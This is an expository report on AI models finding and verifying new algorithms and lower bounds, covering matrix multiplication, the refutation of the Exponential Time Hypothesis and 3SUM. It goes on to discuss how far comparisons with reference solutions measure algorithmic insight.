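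The agent's counts had to match exactly both Orca's counts and those from listing every pattern. Listing every pattern is the stronger check because it follows directly from the definition, but it is feasible only on small or sparse networks, so the protein network could be checked only against Orca. Agreement there would still be convincing, because patterns of up to five nodes have 73 orbits, so about 1.6 million numbers would have to match. Experts, including Orca's original developers, then reviewed the program. One of those developers, Hočevar, is also one of the study's three authors, so the team included the person best placed to find a mistake.

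The evidence on the growth rate is weaker. Poličar and colleagues timed the three methods on random networks of 10,000 nodes with increasing numbers of connections. Running time grew roughly as the fourth power of the number of connections for listing, the third power for Orca and the second power for the new algorithm. In a random network of fixed size, d increases almost in proportion to the number of connections, so the first two results match the known formulas. The third suggests that the new algorithm takes about O(nd²) time, though the paper does not prove this. If that is right, doubling a network's density would also double the new program's lead over Orca.

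Random networks are also easy inputs, because they contain few tightly connected groups. A random network with 10,000 nodes and a million connections has, on average, only about nine groups of five fully connected nodes. A cluster of 100 fully connected nodes has fewer than 5,000 connections but contains about 75 million such groups. If the new algorithm has to find these groups one by one, it could slow down sharply on networks with dense clusters, and the timings on random networks would not show it. Orca's bound has a similar limitation, since it gives the expected time and not the worst case. The new program was much faster on the protein network, which is a real one, but one network doesn't establish a growth rate.

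It is also unclear how new the algorithm is. The paper reports times only for Orca and for listing every pattern, so it doesn't show how the agent's program compares with orbit-counting methods published since 2014. It doesn't describe the algorithm or the sources of its ideas either. There is good evidence that the program's running time grows more slowly than Orca's on random networks, which goes beyond what AlgoTune's models achieved in 2025. Establishing a worst-case bound would require a proof, like the one behind the 3SUM result.

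## Improving on the best known algorithm

An algorithm that beats every published one has no reference solution to compare it with, so it needs a proof that it always gives the right answer and that its number of steps stays below the claimed bound on every input. Language models have contributed such results since 2025, and many more since autumn 2026. Much of the checking now happens in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

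### 48 multiplications instead of 49

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and revise programs, scores each program automatically and revises the best ones further. DeepMind reported a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, according to its announcement as quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users.

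The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices, four for each of the 16 entries of the product. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's seven-product method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Nobody had improved on that for complex numbers since 1969. DeepMind's earlier system, AlphaTensor, had improved on it only for binary arithmetic.

Saving one multiplication matters because the formula also works on blocks. A large n × n matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of blocks, each of size n/4. The formula then replaces one product of size n with 48 products of size n/4 and a fixed number of block additions, which take time proportional to n². If T(n) is the total number of steps,

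T(n) = 48 T(n/4) + c·n²

for some constant c. Each of the 48 smaller products is split again in the same way, and after log₄ n rounds only single numbers remain. There are 48 raised to the power log₄ n of them to multiply, which equals n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.792. The additions do not change this exponent. Strassen's method gives log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

The formula is therefore asymptotically better than Strassen's, but the difference grows slowly. For matrices with about a million rows (4¹⁰), which take ten rounds, Strassen's method needs (49/48)¹⁰ ≈ 1.23 times as many multiplications. AlphaEvolve beat a particular formula for small matrices but did not improve on the best known exponent. Other methods already had a much lower exponent, 2.371339, according to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

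The result was easy to check. One Lean user, whose test is also in the Zulip Chat Archive, replaced the matrix entries with symbols, expanded the formula with a computer algebra program, and compared it with the ordinary product. After simplification, the two were the same algebraic expression, so the formula is correct for all numbers.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a conjecture about 3-SAT, one of the most studied problems in computer science. The input is a list of clauses, each joining up to three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, the clauses "x or y or z" and "not x or not y or z" have eight possible assignments. The first clause rules out the one where all three variables are false, and the second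 rules out the one where x and y are true and z is false, which leaves six solutions.

A program can always try all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a faster method that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time grows like φⁿ, or about 2^(0.694n), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Later algorithms lowered the base to about 1.31, but the running time was still exponential.

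In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is some δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is stronger than P ≠ NP, which implies only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH without being polynomial.

The refutation shows that no such δ exists. In the version that Cook quotes, by Shiva Kintali, there is an algorithm for every ε > 0 that solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in at most

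C · (n + m + 1)^c · 2^(εn)

bit operations, where C and c depend on ε but not on the input. The table shows only the exponential factor, for 1,000 variables.

| Method | Exponential factor | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 2ⁿ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 2^(0.694n) | 2⁶⁹⁴ |
| New algorithm with ε = 0.1 | 2^(0.1n) | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| New algorithm with ε = 0.01 | 2^(0.01n) | 2¹⁰ |

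The last two rows leave out C and c, which can be arbitrarily large for small ε, so the enormous gain they appear to show may not hold in practice.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a single algorithm rather than a family. It runs in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. It also counts the solutions, so for the two clauses above it would return 6 rather than just "yes". An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the proof has a Lean version. The page hosting the paper labels it as mostly AI-generated text of which people understand "some parts".

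### How the proof works

Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof the day OpenAI announced the result. His version has four stages: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation.

The first two are older techniques that prepare the input. A formula with n variables can have on the order of n³ clauses, which is too many for the later steps. Standard sparsification replaces the formula with at most 2^(εn/2) formulas that each have at most Kn clauses, where K depends only on ε. The original formula has a solution exactly when at least one of the new ones does.

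The next stage limits how often each variable occurs. If x occurs in five clauses, the usual trick gives each occurrence its own copy, x₁ to x₅, and adds the clauses "not x₁ or x₂", "not x₂ or x₃" and so on, ending with "not x₅ or x₁". If any copy is true, these clauses force the next to be true, and so on around the circle, so all five must have the same value. Each copy now occurs in three clauses. A formula with Kn clauses has at most 3Kn occurrences, so the new formula has at most 3Kn variables.

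That is more variables than at the start, so the remaining stages have to be very efficient. If they take 2^(δN) steps for a formula with N variables, the total exponent is

εn/2 + 3Kδn

and choosing δ = ε/(6K) makes this exactly εn. K grows as ε shrinks, so δ has to shrink much faster than ε. This is one reason why the constants become so large.

The saving must therefore come from spectral replacement and rational interpolation. The number of solutions is a sum over all assignments of a product with one factor per clause. The factor is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, so each solution adds 1 to the sum and every other assignment adds 0. Spectral replacement presumably swaps parts of this sum for others that are faster to evaluate. Interpolation recovers a function from its values at several points, as two points determine a line, and rational interpolation does the same for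 a ratio of two polynomials. Counting algorithms often use it to get an exact count from several easier calculations.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that needs none of the specialist background. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their account of using AI. They relied on ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but they say the main ideas were their own. The model-written proofs had already settled the question, which must have helped, since it is easier to look for a simple proof of something known to be true.

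### When the new algorithm beats brute force

Neither company's algorithm will ever be used to solve a 3-SAT problem faster. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's analysis found its algorithm faster than brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. This threshold is second-hand, and Anthropic's abstract doesn't give one.

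The figure for OpenAI's algorithm is better documented. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search, and published a script that repeats the calculation. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the bound of the main theorem, is also an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 (about 10^39456) variables and clauses. These sizes are only lower bounds on where the algorithm could start to beat brute force. The reported 10^10000 for Anthropic's algorithm is smaller than either number, but still far too large for any formula that could be used in practice.

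Szeider also read the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean. Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but people have to check that the statement means what its authors intended. He found that it expresses the intended result correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

The refutation indirectly affects other algorithms. Like the 3SUM assumption described earlier, ETH was a starting point for proofs that other problems are hard. So was SETH, a stronger version that also covers longer clauses and is now false as well. One of the best-known examples concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. The textbook dynamic program takes quadratic time, and Backurs and Indyk proved in 2015 that no algorithm could improve on this by a fixed power unless SETH is false. Their theorem is still correct,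 but it no longer gives any reason to think that quadratic time is necessary, and it doesn't supply a faster algorithm.

### How to reach 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent that algorithms can approach. OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4. Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* then gave an explicit algorithm that shows where the 9/4 comes from. Shpilka (2026) gave another explicit algorithm the same month in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

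Pass's method, like Strassen's, starts from a fixed formula and applies it recursively. If the formula multiplies a v × v grid of blocks with r block products, the exponent is log_v r. To find a good formula, Pass works with polynomials whose coefficients can be matrices and looks for ways to compute many polynomial products with fewer multiplications.

The basic trick is a sum in which most terms cancel. Suppose that we want to multiply the same A by several polynomials P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We can instead multiply A by the differences

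E₁ = P₁ − zP₂, E₂ = P₂ − zP₃, …

and add up the results, after multiplying the second by z, the third by z² and so on. The middle terms cancel, leaving only the first product and the last, far apart in the powers of z. The gap between them is empty, so it has room for one more product. To fill it, Pass adds the coefficients of another polynomial Q to the differences, each multiplied by a symbol ε that keeps them separate from everything else.

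The smallest case can be checked by hand. Let A = 2, P₁ = 3, P₂ = 5, P₃ = 7 and Q = 4. The two differences are

E₁ = 3 − 5z + 4εz and E₂ = 5 − 7z

and multiplying each by A gives

AE₁ = 6 − 10z + 8εz and AE₂ = 10 − 14z.

Then AE₁ + z·AE₂ = 6 + 8εz − 14z². This contains 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 4 = 8 and 2 × 7 = 14. Ignoring the ε term in AE₁ gives the remaining product, 2 × 5 = 10, so two polynomial multiplications produce all four products.

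This saves nothing with single numbers, because each of the two multiplications involves a polynomial with two coefficients, so there are still four multiplications of numbers. It helps with longer polynomials, where one extra coefficient adds little. In general, c multiplications yield c + 2 products, a gain of a factor of 1 + 2/c. If the original polynomials have c/3 coefficients each, the extra coefficient makes them longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c. OpenAI's original construction got three products from one multiplication, which is the case c = 1.

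Applying the trick in many variables at once compounds both factors, and a further step shrinks all the dimensions of the matrices together. For a given c, Pass's method can reach any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

| c | Exponent approached |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3668 |
| 100 | 2.2613 |
| 1,000 | 2.2511 |

Setting c = 10 already gives an exponent below 2.371177, the best known before OpenAI's results. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the exponent tends to 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are too large for it to be practical on any real input.

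### Why the exponent can't be lower

Researchers had long hoped that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, would turn out to be 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes as the field's goal. No method can go below 2, because it must produce n² entries. The known lower bounds ruled out little more. The one usually cited, 2.5n² multiplications, also has exponent 2.

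On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result in detail. For every n of at least 2, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. For small matrices, this bound is weaker than the older ones. It exceeds n² only when n is above 16, and 2.5n² only when n is above 625. But it grows faster than they do, which is what matters for the exponent.

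Unlike the algorithms above, which show that a growth rate is achievable, this result is a lower bound, which applies to every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Together, the October and November results mean that no person or model will find a matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent below 9/4. Pass's algorithm takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for every γ > 0, so it could still be improved by a constant factor or by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n.

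The proof is by contradiction. The paper shows that an algorithm with an exponent clearly below 9/4 could be used to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Each node in the network takes at most three bits as input. The shrinking could be repeated, making the networks smaller and smaller. But a separate theorem, proved with the help of companion papers from the same day, limits how small they can be, so no such algorithm can exist.

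OpenAI has formalized part of the result in Lean. The formal theorem gives an exponent of 9/4 over every field (any number system with the usual arithmetic, such as the rational or complex numbers) for programs that use addition, subtraction and multiplication. It omits the explicit bound of n^(9/4)/2 and doesn't cover division, which the paper's theorem allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields.

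The paper also contains a result that OpenAI had not pointed out. According to a *New Scientist* report of 4 December, summarized in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one step in the proof concerns Boolean circuits, the networks of simple logic gates from which computers are built. That step shows that a circuit for deciding whether all items in a list are different must have more gates than any fixed multiple of the input's length. Theorists had been looking for such a bound for a natural problem since the 1970s. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated".

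### How often a model succeeds

Matrix multiplication and 3-SAT are the most famous cases, but OpenAI's October collection has many more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, groups 73 papers in theoretical computer science into 40 families. Several give faster algorithms for textbook problems, including multiplying large integers and computing Fourier transforms, both in fewer than n log n steps. The fast Fourier transform, which dates from 1965 and solved the string-matching contest problem described earlier, takes n log n steps.

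The improvement is small for Subset Sum, another problem in the collection, where the task is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The classic method splits the numbers into two halves, lists all 2^(n/2) sums of each half, and looks for a pair of sums, one from each half, that reaches the target. It takes roughly 2^(0.5n) time, and the new algorithm takes O(2^(0.49n)). If the hidden constants are equal, the new algorithm is twice as fast for 100 numbers and about 1,000 times as fast for 1,000 numbers, but it would still need 2⁴⁹⁰ steps for 1,000 numbers.

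The results above include only successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems from all of mathematics and published results on 372, or about 9 per cent. Of these results, 63 per cent are full solutions and another 27 per cent solve special cases. Each took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, a 9 per cent success rate makes it worthwhile to try thousands of problems. The rate for algorithms alone may be different.

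Discovering a result now takes little effort compared with understanding it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published with the ETH result, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them. About 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Readers have to check the rest themselves, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of those papers because of a sign error.

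### Simplifying published algorithms

Kintali, Pass, Mazor and Shpilka all made a model's result easier to understand. In *Can LLMs be Used to Simplify Algorithms?*, El-Hayek, Henzinger and Zheng (2026) instead asked models to simplify algorithms that people had published. In July 2026, they gave three commercial models ten research papers from their own field, each with a complicated algorithm or proof. Simpler algorithms had already been published for six of the ten problems, but the researchers did not give these to the models.

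The researchers ran every problem twice with each model, once with a prompt that told the model not to look for the solution online and once without that instruction. They then read and sorted all 60 answers.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New simplification | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Simpler algorithm already in the literature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct reduction to another problem | 2 | 4 | 2 |
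| Correct, but no real benefit | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gave up | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3 | 1 | 17 |

The models found new simplifications for three of the ten problems. The simplifications were significant for two of these problems. For the third, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude each made a minor simplification with either prompt. Gemini usually answered within a few minutes, while the other two models worked for up to 250 minutes. El-Hayek and colleagues ran each prompt only once and treat the results as case studies.

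Both models returned known simplifications more often when the prompt didn't discourage searching. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on five problems, compared with one when searching was discouraged, and Claude on four, compared with two. On one problem, Claude produced a new algorithm when told not to search and a known one when free to search. A single run isn't enough to establish that searching caused the difference, but a model that finds a good published answer may not look for another.

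One of the two significant results simplifies an algorithm without making it faster. The algorithm finds the minimum cut of a network, the smallest set of connections whose removal splits the network in two. Kawarabayashi and Thorup had a method that takes time proportional to m, the number of connections, times a power of log m. Saranurak later found a conceptually simpler one that takes m^(1+o(1)) time, which allows a larger extra factor. GPT-5.6 Sol simplified Saranurak's method further by merging two of its steps, one of which had to be repeated, into a single harsher step. The new algorithm has the same bound as Saranurak's, so its guarantee is slightly worse than Kawarabayashi and Thorup's, but it is easier to understand, implement and extend. El-Hayek and colleagues used the same idea to simplify a method for networks that change over time.

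The other result did improve a bound, though not one on running time. The problem is to colour the nodes of a network so that no two neighbours have the same colour. If no node has more than Δ neighbours, Δ + 1 colours are enough, because a node's neighbours can use at most Δ of them. The algorithm must give each node a short list of allowed colours before it sees the network. The lists must still allow a valid colouring. The original paper achieved lists of length O(log n) with a simple algorithm but a difficult proof. A later paper by Assadi and Yazdanyar, which the models did not receive, had a simple proof but longer lists, averaging O(log² n) colours.

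Claude's algorithm also has a simple proof, and its lists have an average length of O(log n · log Δ). It gives every node a suitably chosen random number, then goes through the nodes in increasing order of these numbers and gives each a colour from its list that no neighbour has used. With a million nodes and at most 30 neighbours each, log n is about 20 and log Δ about 5. Ignoring constants, the lists would have about 100 colours, compared with 400 for Assadi and Yazdanyar and 20 for the original algorithm. Claude's algorithm therefore improves on the best earlier algorithm that has a simple proof, but not on the best algorithm overall. If some node is connected to nearly all the others, log Δ is almost as large as log n and the improvement disappears.

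## What a comparison with a reference solution shows about insight

A comparison with a reference solution doesn't by itself show whether a model has algorithmic insight, which is roughly the ability to find the property that makes a faster algorithm possible in a problem one has not seen solved. In the exercise on rotated lists, that property was that a sorted list read in a circle drops at most once. People conclude that a model doesn't understand algorithms if its program is slower than the reference, and that it does if the program is as fast. Both conclusions need further premises, which are often false.

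### When the model's program is slower

In full, the argument from failure is this:

Premise 1: The reference solution has a lower growth rate than the program the model returned.

Premise 2: If the model had been able to find the faster algorithm, it would have returned it.

Premise 3: A model that can't find this algorithm lacks algorithmic insight.

Conclusion: The model lacks algorithmic insight.

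Analysing a model's program and the reference solution will usually show which has the lower growth rate, but an ENAMEL score won't, because it also depends on the implementation. GPT-4 has no separate score on the 20 problems that Qiu and colleagues chose to test algorithm design, so there is no such score to use as evidence of its insight.

It is much harder to show that an able model would have returned the faster algorithm. HumanEval's prompts never mention large inputs, so simple code was a sensible answer. Suppose a model gets the simple program right 95 per cent of the time and the faster one 70 per cent of the time. Someone with a list of 50 items should want the simple program, since both finish instantly and the simple one is more often correct. But if the simple program scores 0.6 on ENAMEL when it is correct and the faster one scores 1, their averages are 0.57 and 0.70, so the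 program that is worse for this user gets the higher score. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when GPT-4 wrote more correct programs than GPT-4 Turbo but had a lower efficiency score. Qiu and colleagues suggest that naive algorithms are easier to get right.

They also answer the objection. Asking two open models for the most efficient algorithm hardly changed their scores, and a model that can produce a faster algorithm should do so when asked. But this result covers only those two models. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did much better when it had to compare algorithms first, so testers have to check for each model whether a slow program reflects inability.

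The number of attempts also matters, because a model that finds the faster algorithm in one attempt out of five will miss it 80 per cent of the time if it is tried only once. Qiu and colleagues took only a single answer from the largest commercial models. Ruling out a 3 per cent chance of success with 95 per cent confidence takes about a hundred failures in a row, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Smaller models did get a hundred attempts. On the 20 design problems, Llama 3 70B had the highest eff@1 of any model sampled, 0.246, while Code Llama 70B Python, an older programming model from Meta, had 0.018. With a hundred attempts, Code Llama scored 0.402 and Llama 3 scored 0.359. Much of Code Llama's rise came from having more chances to write a correct program, because only a tenth of its programs for these problems were correct. Still, ranking the two models' insight by these scores would give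 opposite results for one attempt and for a hundred.

The human expert could also run several versions of a program before choosing one, whereas the models wrote theirs without running anything. A person who couldn't test their code would probably also avoid a forty-line suffix automaton. This objection is limited, though, because the AlgoTune agents of 2025 could run and time their programs and still produced only modest speedups, without algorithmic improvements.

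Even if a model can't find the algorithm however often it tries, it may only lack a piece of knowledge. In problem 154, for example, a solver could easily think of doubling the string without knowing a linear-time method for finding shared stretches.

Experts also fail to find faster algorithms, so failing to find one doesn't show a lack of insight. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM has a lower growth rate than anything people had found in decades of work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who have spent years on such algorithms, had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Their failure shows only that they didn't find this algorithm with the identities they tried. A model's failure is likewise evidence only about that model with a particular prompt, number of attempts and set of tools.

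### When the model's program keeps up

The argument from success is shorter:

Premise 1: The model's program has the same growth rate as the reference solution.

Premise 2: The model could have produced such a program only by finding the key idea itself.

Conclusion: The model has algorithmic insight.

The most obvious alternative to insight is recall. Qiu and colleagues put their benchmark on GitHub, and even a model that had seen only their paper would have a large advantage. One table gives a one-line description of the expert's method for each of the five hard problems. For problem 109, the method is to check whether the list "has at most one inversion", which is the whole insight, and an appendix prints the code. Other researchers need this material to check the scores, but any new model may have trained on it, so the same score becomes weaker evidence of insight over time.

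A model can also succeed by making many attempts and filtering them well. If it writes the fast program 1 per cent of the time, it has a 63 per cent chance of writing it at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than 99.99 per cent chance in 1,000. Eff@100 scores a model on the best of its 100 programs, but a user without the benchmark's tests would have to find that program unaided. If the solver writes the tests itself, as Nvidia's system did in the last round of its search on the 2026 olympiad problems, choosing the right program is part of its own work, as it is for a human contestant.

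Finally, the problem statement can reveal the target, as contest input limits do and the prompts in the reinvention experiments did. Stating the input size tells the model what to look for, but without it, simple code is a reasonable answer.

The discovery of the 3SUM algorithm avoids most of these objections. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard on average. The problem is to find a group of nodes in a network whose connection weights add up to zero. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for it, first for average inputs and then for the worst case, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. There was no published solution to recall, and the task gave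 no target growth rate. Many theorists believed that no such algorithm existed, which if anything would have discouraged the search.

The remaining doubt is about selection. The model also worked on other open problems, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't report how many it failed to solve.

### How good is the reference?

In both arguments, the reference solution is a fixed standard. Qiu and colleagues write that their expert designed "the best algorithm" for every problem, but they don't guarantee that it is optimal. A guarantee would require a lower bound, and for most problems the only one available is the time needed to read the input.

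In problem 40, which is 3SUM, the expert's quadratic solution did not have the best known growth rate even in 2024. Baran, Demaine and Pǎtraşcu, in *Subquadratic Algorithms for 3SUM*, had long before given an algorithm for integers that takes at most about

n² · (log log n)² / (log n)²

steps. For a million numbers, this is about 21 times fewer than n², ignoring constants, and the factor grows without limit. By the definition used throughout, their algorithm is asymptotically better than the reference solution.

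The closest result to a proof that n² was optimal covered only algorithms that learn about the numbers by testing whether a weighted sum of three of them is positive, negative or zero. Theorists proved that such an algorithm needs on the order of n² tests, or about 10¹² for a million numbers. But if each test may involve six numbers, O(n log² n) tests are enough, or about 4 × 10⁸, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out. That count leaves out the work of deciding which tests to make, so it didn't give a faster program. It suggested, though, that the quadratic bound came from the restriction to three numbers per test and not from 3SUM itself.

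The results of late 2026 changed the best known growth rates for several related problems, but not for all of them.

| Problem | Best known exponent before October 2026 | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, integers | 2 | 1.9992 |
| 3SUM, real numbers | 2 | 1.998, with randomization |
| Do five numbers sum to zero? | 3 | Below 3, with randomization, for integers |
| Do four numbers sum to zero? | 2 | Still 2 |
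| Do three of n points lie on a line? | 2 | Still 2 |

The result for five numbers is by Chan and colleagues, who improved the exponent for every odd count from five up. None of the figures in the last column has a matching lower bound. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say that their exponents "can certainly be improved", and they left out slightly faster algorithms because these were much more complicated. The indirect support for the quadratic bound for points on a line rested on the assumed difficulty of 3SUM, so the bound has lost that support, as the bound for edit distance lost its own.

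In September 2026, a program that used the n² method for 3SUM matched the growth rate that most theorists thought nearly optimal. A month later the same program was clearly behind the best known algorithm, though the ability of the model that wrote it had not changed. If the reference were always the best known algorithm, a model's score would therefore change whenever somebody published a faster one. This would also penalize good judgment, because the quadratic program is still the right one to use, just as exhaustive search is still faster than the new 3-SAT algorithms on any formula of realistic size.

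The simpler 3SUM algorithm by Chan and colleagues shows how close a reference solution can be to being beaten when it hasn't been proved optimal. It writes each number in binary and treats it as the set of positions that hold a 1. If two numbers share no such position, adding them involves no carrying, so the sum's set is the two sets combined. For example, 9 is 1001 and 6 is 0110, and their sum, 15, is 1111. The trick fails for 5 (0101) and 6 (0110) because both have a 1 in the same position. The algorithm therefore scrambles all the numbers at random, in a way that preserves sums, and repeats this until a solution is likely to have met the condition at least once. The remaining task is to check whether a given set splits into two sets from the list.

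A standard dynamic program answers that question for all sets at once, which is too slow. Chan and colleagues run it in advance only for small sets, then complete just the part of the table below each set they need. Other researchers had published this shortcut in 2010 for a different purpose, but nobody had used it to get a faster 3SUM algorithm, so the hard part was evidently seeing that it applied.

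A faster algorithm can come without an explanation of its idea. Chan and colleagues mention an AI-generated 3SUM solution that someone had posted online with a Lean verification but no human-written explanation. They could say only that it "appeared to use subset convolution", the technique they also use. Lean can verify that such an algorithm is correct and fast, but someone still has to read it to find out what insight it contains, if any.

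### A lookup table and a rediscoverer

A program with a table of every published contest problem and its fastest published solution would match the reference on all of them just by looking up each problem and copying the answer. It would also score about 1 on ENAMEL if that benchmark's problems were added to the table. Nobody would credit the program with insight, and testing it on more published problems wouldn't change that.

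The table shows that matching a reference solution doesn't imply insight, but it isn't evidence that real models work this way. Real models solve many problems that experts wrote for a test and never published, and the table would solve none of these. A table that ignored names and wording would still solve a problem whose story had been rewritten, but it would return the old solution if the problem itself had changed. Returning the old solution was also GPT-4o's most common mistake on AlgoBench's altered problems, so some models sometimes behave like this table.

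Imagine a solver that has never read anything about algorithms. Given only a problem statement, it can work out binary search, Dijkstra's algorithm, the fast Fourier transform and everything else in the textbooks, but it has never found an algorithm that people didn't already have. On published problems it returns the same programs as the table, so we can't distinguish the two by comparing their programs with reference solutions. We can't distinguish them by counting new algorithms either, because neither has found any.

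The solver still seems to have a great deal of insight. Anyone who denies this would also have to deny that nearly all programmers have insight, including most contest medalists. On new problems that known ideas can solve, the solver would do about as well as on old ones, while the table would fail.

A solver could rederive every known algorithm and still solve no open problem, because the known algorithms are on the whole the ones that were easier to find. The boundary between known and open also depends in part on when each algorithm happened to be found. The n^1.9992 algorithm became known in October 2026 without becoming any easier to derive, so a solver able to derive it in November could have done so in September, when it was still unknown.

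Producing something new isn't proof of insight either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest searching by computer for better algebraic identities on which to build faster algorithms. A program could find such an identity, and so an algorithm with a lower growth rate, by trying combinations until one passed an algebraic check, without anything we would call understanding.

### A quadratic program that beats a linear one

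*Minimal Absent Words Ten Years Later* (Innocenti, 2026) studies a problem that makes it doubtful whether a lower growth rate marks the better algorithm, as this report has assumed so far. A minimal absent word of a genome is a sequence of letters that doesn't occur in the genome, but does if we remove either its first or its last letter. For example, TACT is a minimal absent word of a genome that contains TAC and ACT but not TACT. Biologists use such words to compare species and to look for short sequences that a pathogen has and its host lacks.

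A program from 2009 finds these words in quadratic time in the worst case. Its 2014 successor, MAW, takes linear time. Innocenti ran both on four laptops, using two human chromosomes of 40 million and 230 million bases.

| Laptop | Chromosome 21, 2009 program | Chromosome 21, linear program | Chromosome 1, 2009 program | Chromosome 1, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 119 s | 123 s | 1,456 s | 575 s |
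| 2019 | 105 s | 73 s | 851 s | 484 s |
| 2021 | 28 s | 48 s | 212 s | 306 s |
| 2023 | 26 s | 43 s | 180 s | 276 s |

On the two newest laptops, the program with quadratic worst-case running time was faster than the linear one on both chromosomes. Human DNA evidently doesn't come close to that worst case. Chromosome 1 is 5.7 times as long as chromosome 21, so quadratic growth would have multiplied the program's running time by 33, but on the 2021 laptop the time rose only 7.6-fold, compared with 6.4-fold for the linear program. If both trends continued, the linear program would catch up at roughly ten billion bases, about three times the length of the human genome. Either program would need several hundred gigabytes of memory for an input that long.

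The comparison slightly favors the 2009 program, which only counted the words in these runs, while the linear program wrote them out. When both wrote them out for chromosome 21 on the 2021 laptop, the 2009 program was still faster, but by less, taking 38 seconds against 48. The 1,456-second figure is also unreliable, because the 2012 laptop had almost run out of memory and its two runs took 946 and 1,967 seconds.

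Suppose a benchmark used the 2009 program as its reference and timed solutions on a 2021 laptop. A model that returned the linear algorithm would look worse than the reference, and anyone applying the argument from failure would conclude that the model lacked insight, even though its algorithm has a better growth rate. If the benchmark had used the 2012 laptop and chromosome 1, the same answer would have looked like a great success.

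Innocenti had Claude write a new program, which took 1.1 seconds on chromosome 1 on the 2021 laptop. That is 49 times faster than the fastest earlier program and almost 200 times faster than the 2009 one. Its growth rate is no better than its predecessors', and it gains its speed by treating short and long words differently. If we remove the first and last letters of a minimal absent word, the remaining part must occur at least twice in the genome. Most of these repeats are short, and the laptop's graphics processor can find them by sorting short pieces of the genome. Only the 5 to 7 per cent of bases in long repeats need the computationally demanding index that earlier programs built for the whole genome. Innocenti did not measure how much of the gain came from this division and how much from the graphics processor.

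Most of the parts were old, including the scan, the sorting method and the software library that builds the index. The division by length was new as far as Innocenti and Claude could find, as was a proof that restricting the index to repeated regions misses no words. Claude wrote the paper, so its account of what was new needs an independent check. The division came up only after Innocenti objected that the longest words are very long, so the idea came partly from the conversation. The output is better established, because the program's counts for the human genome agree with those of a 2015 supercomputer run at every length, for all 8.4 billion words.

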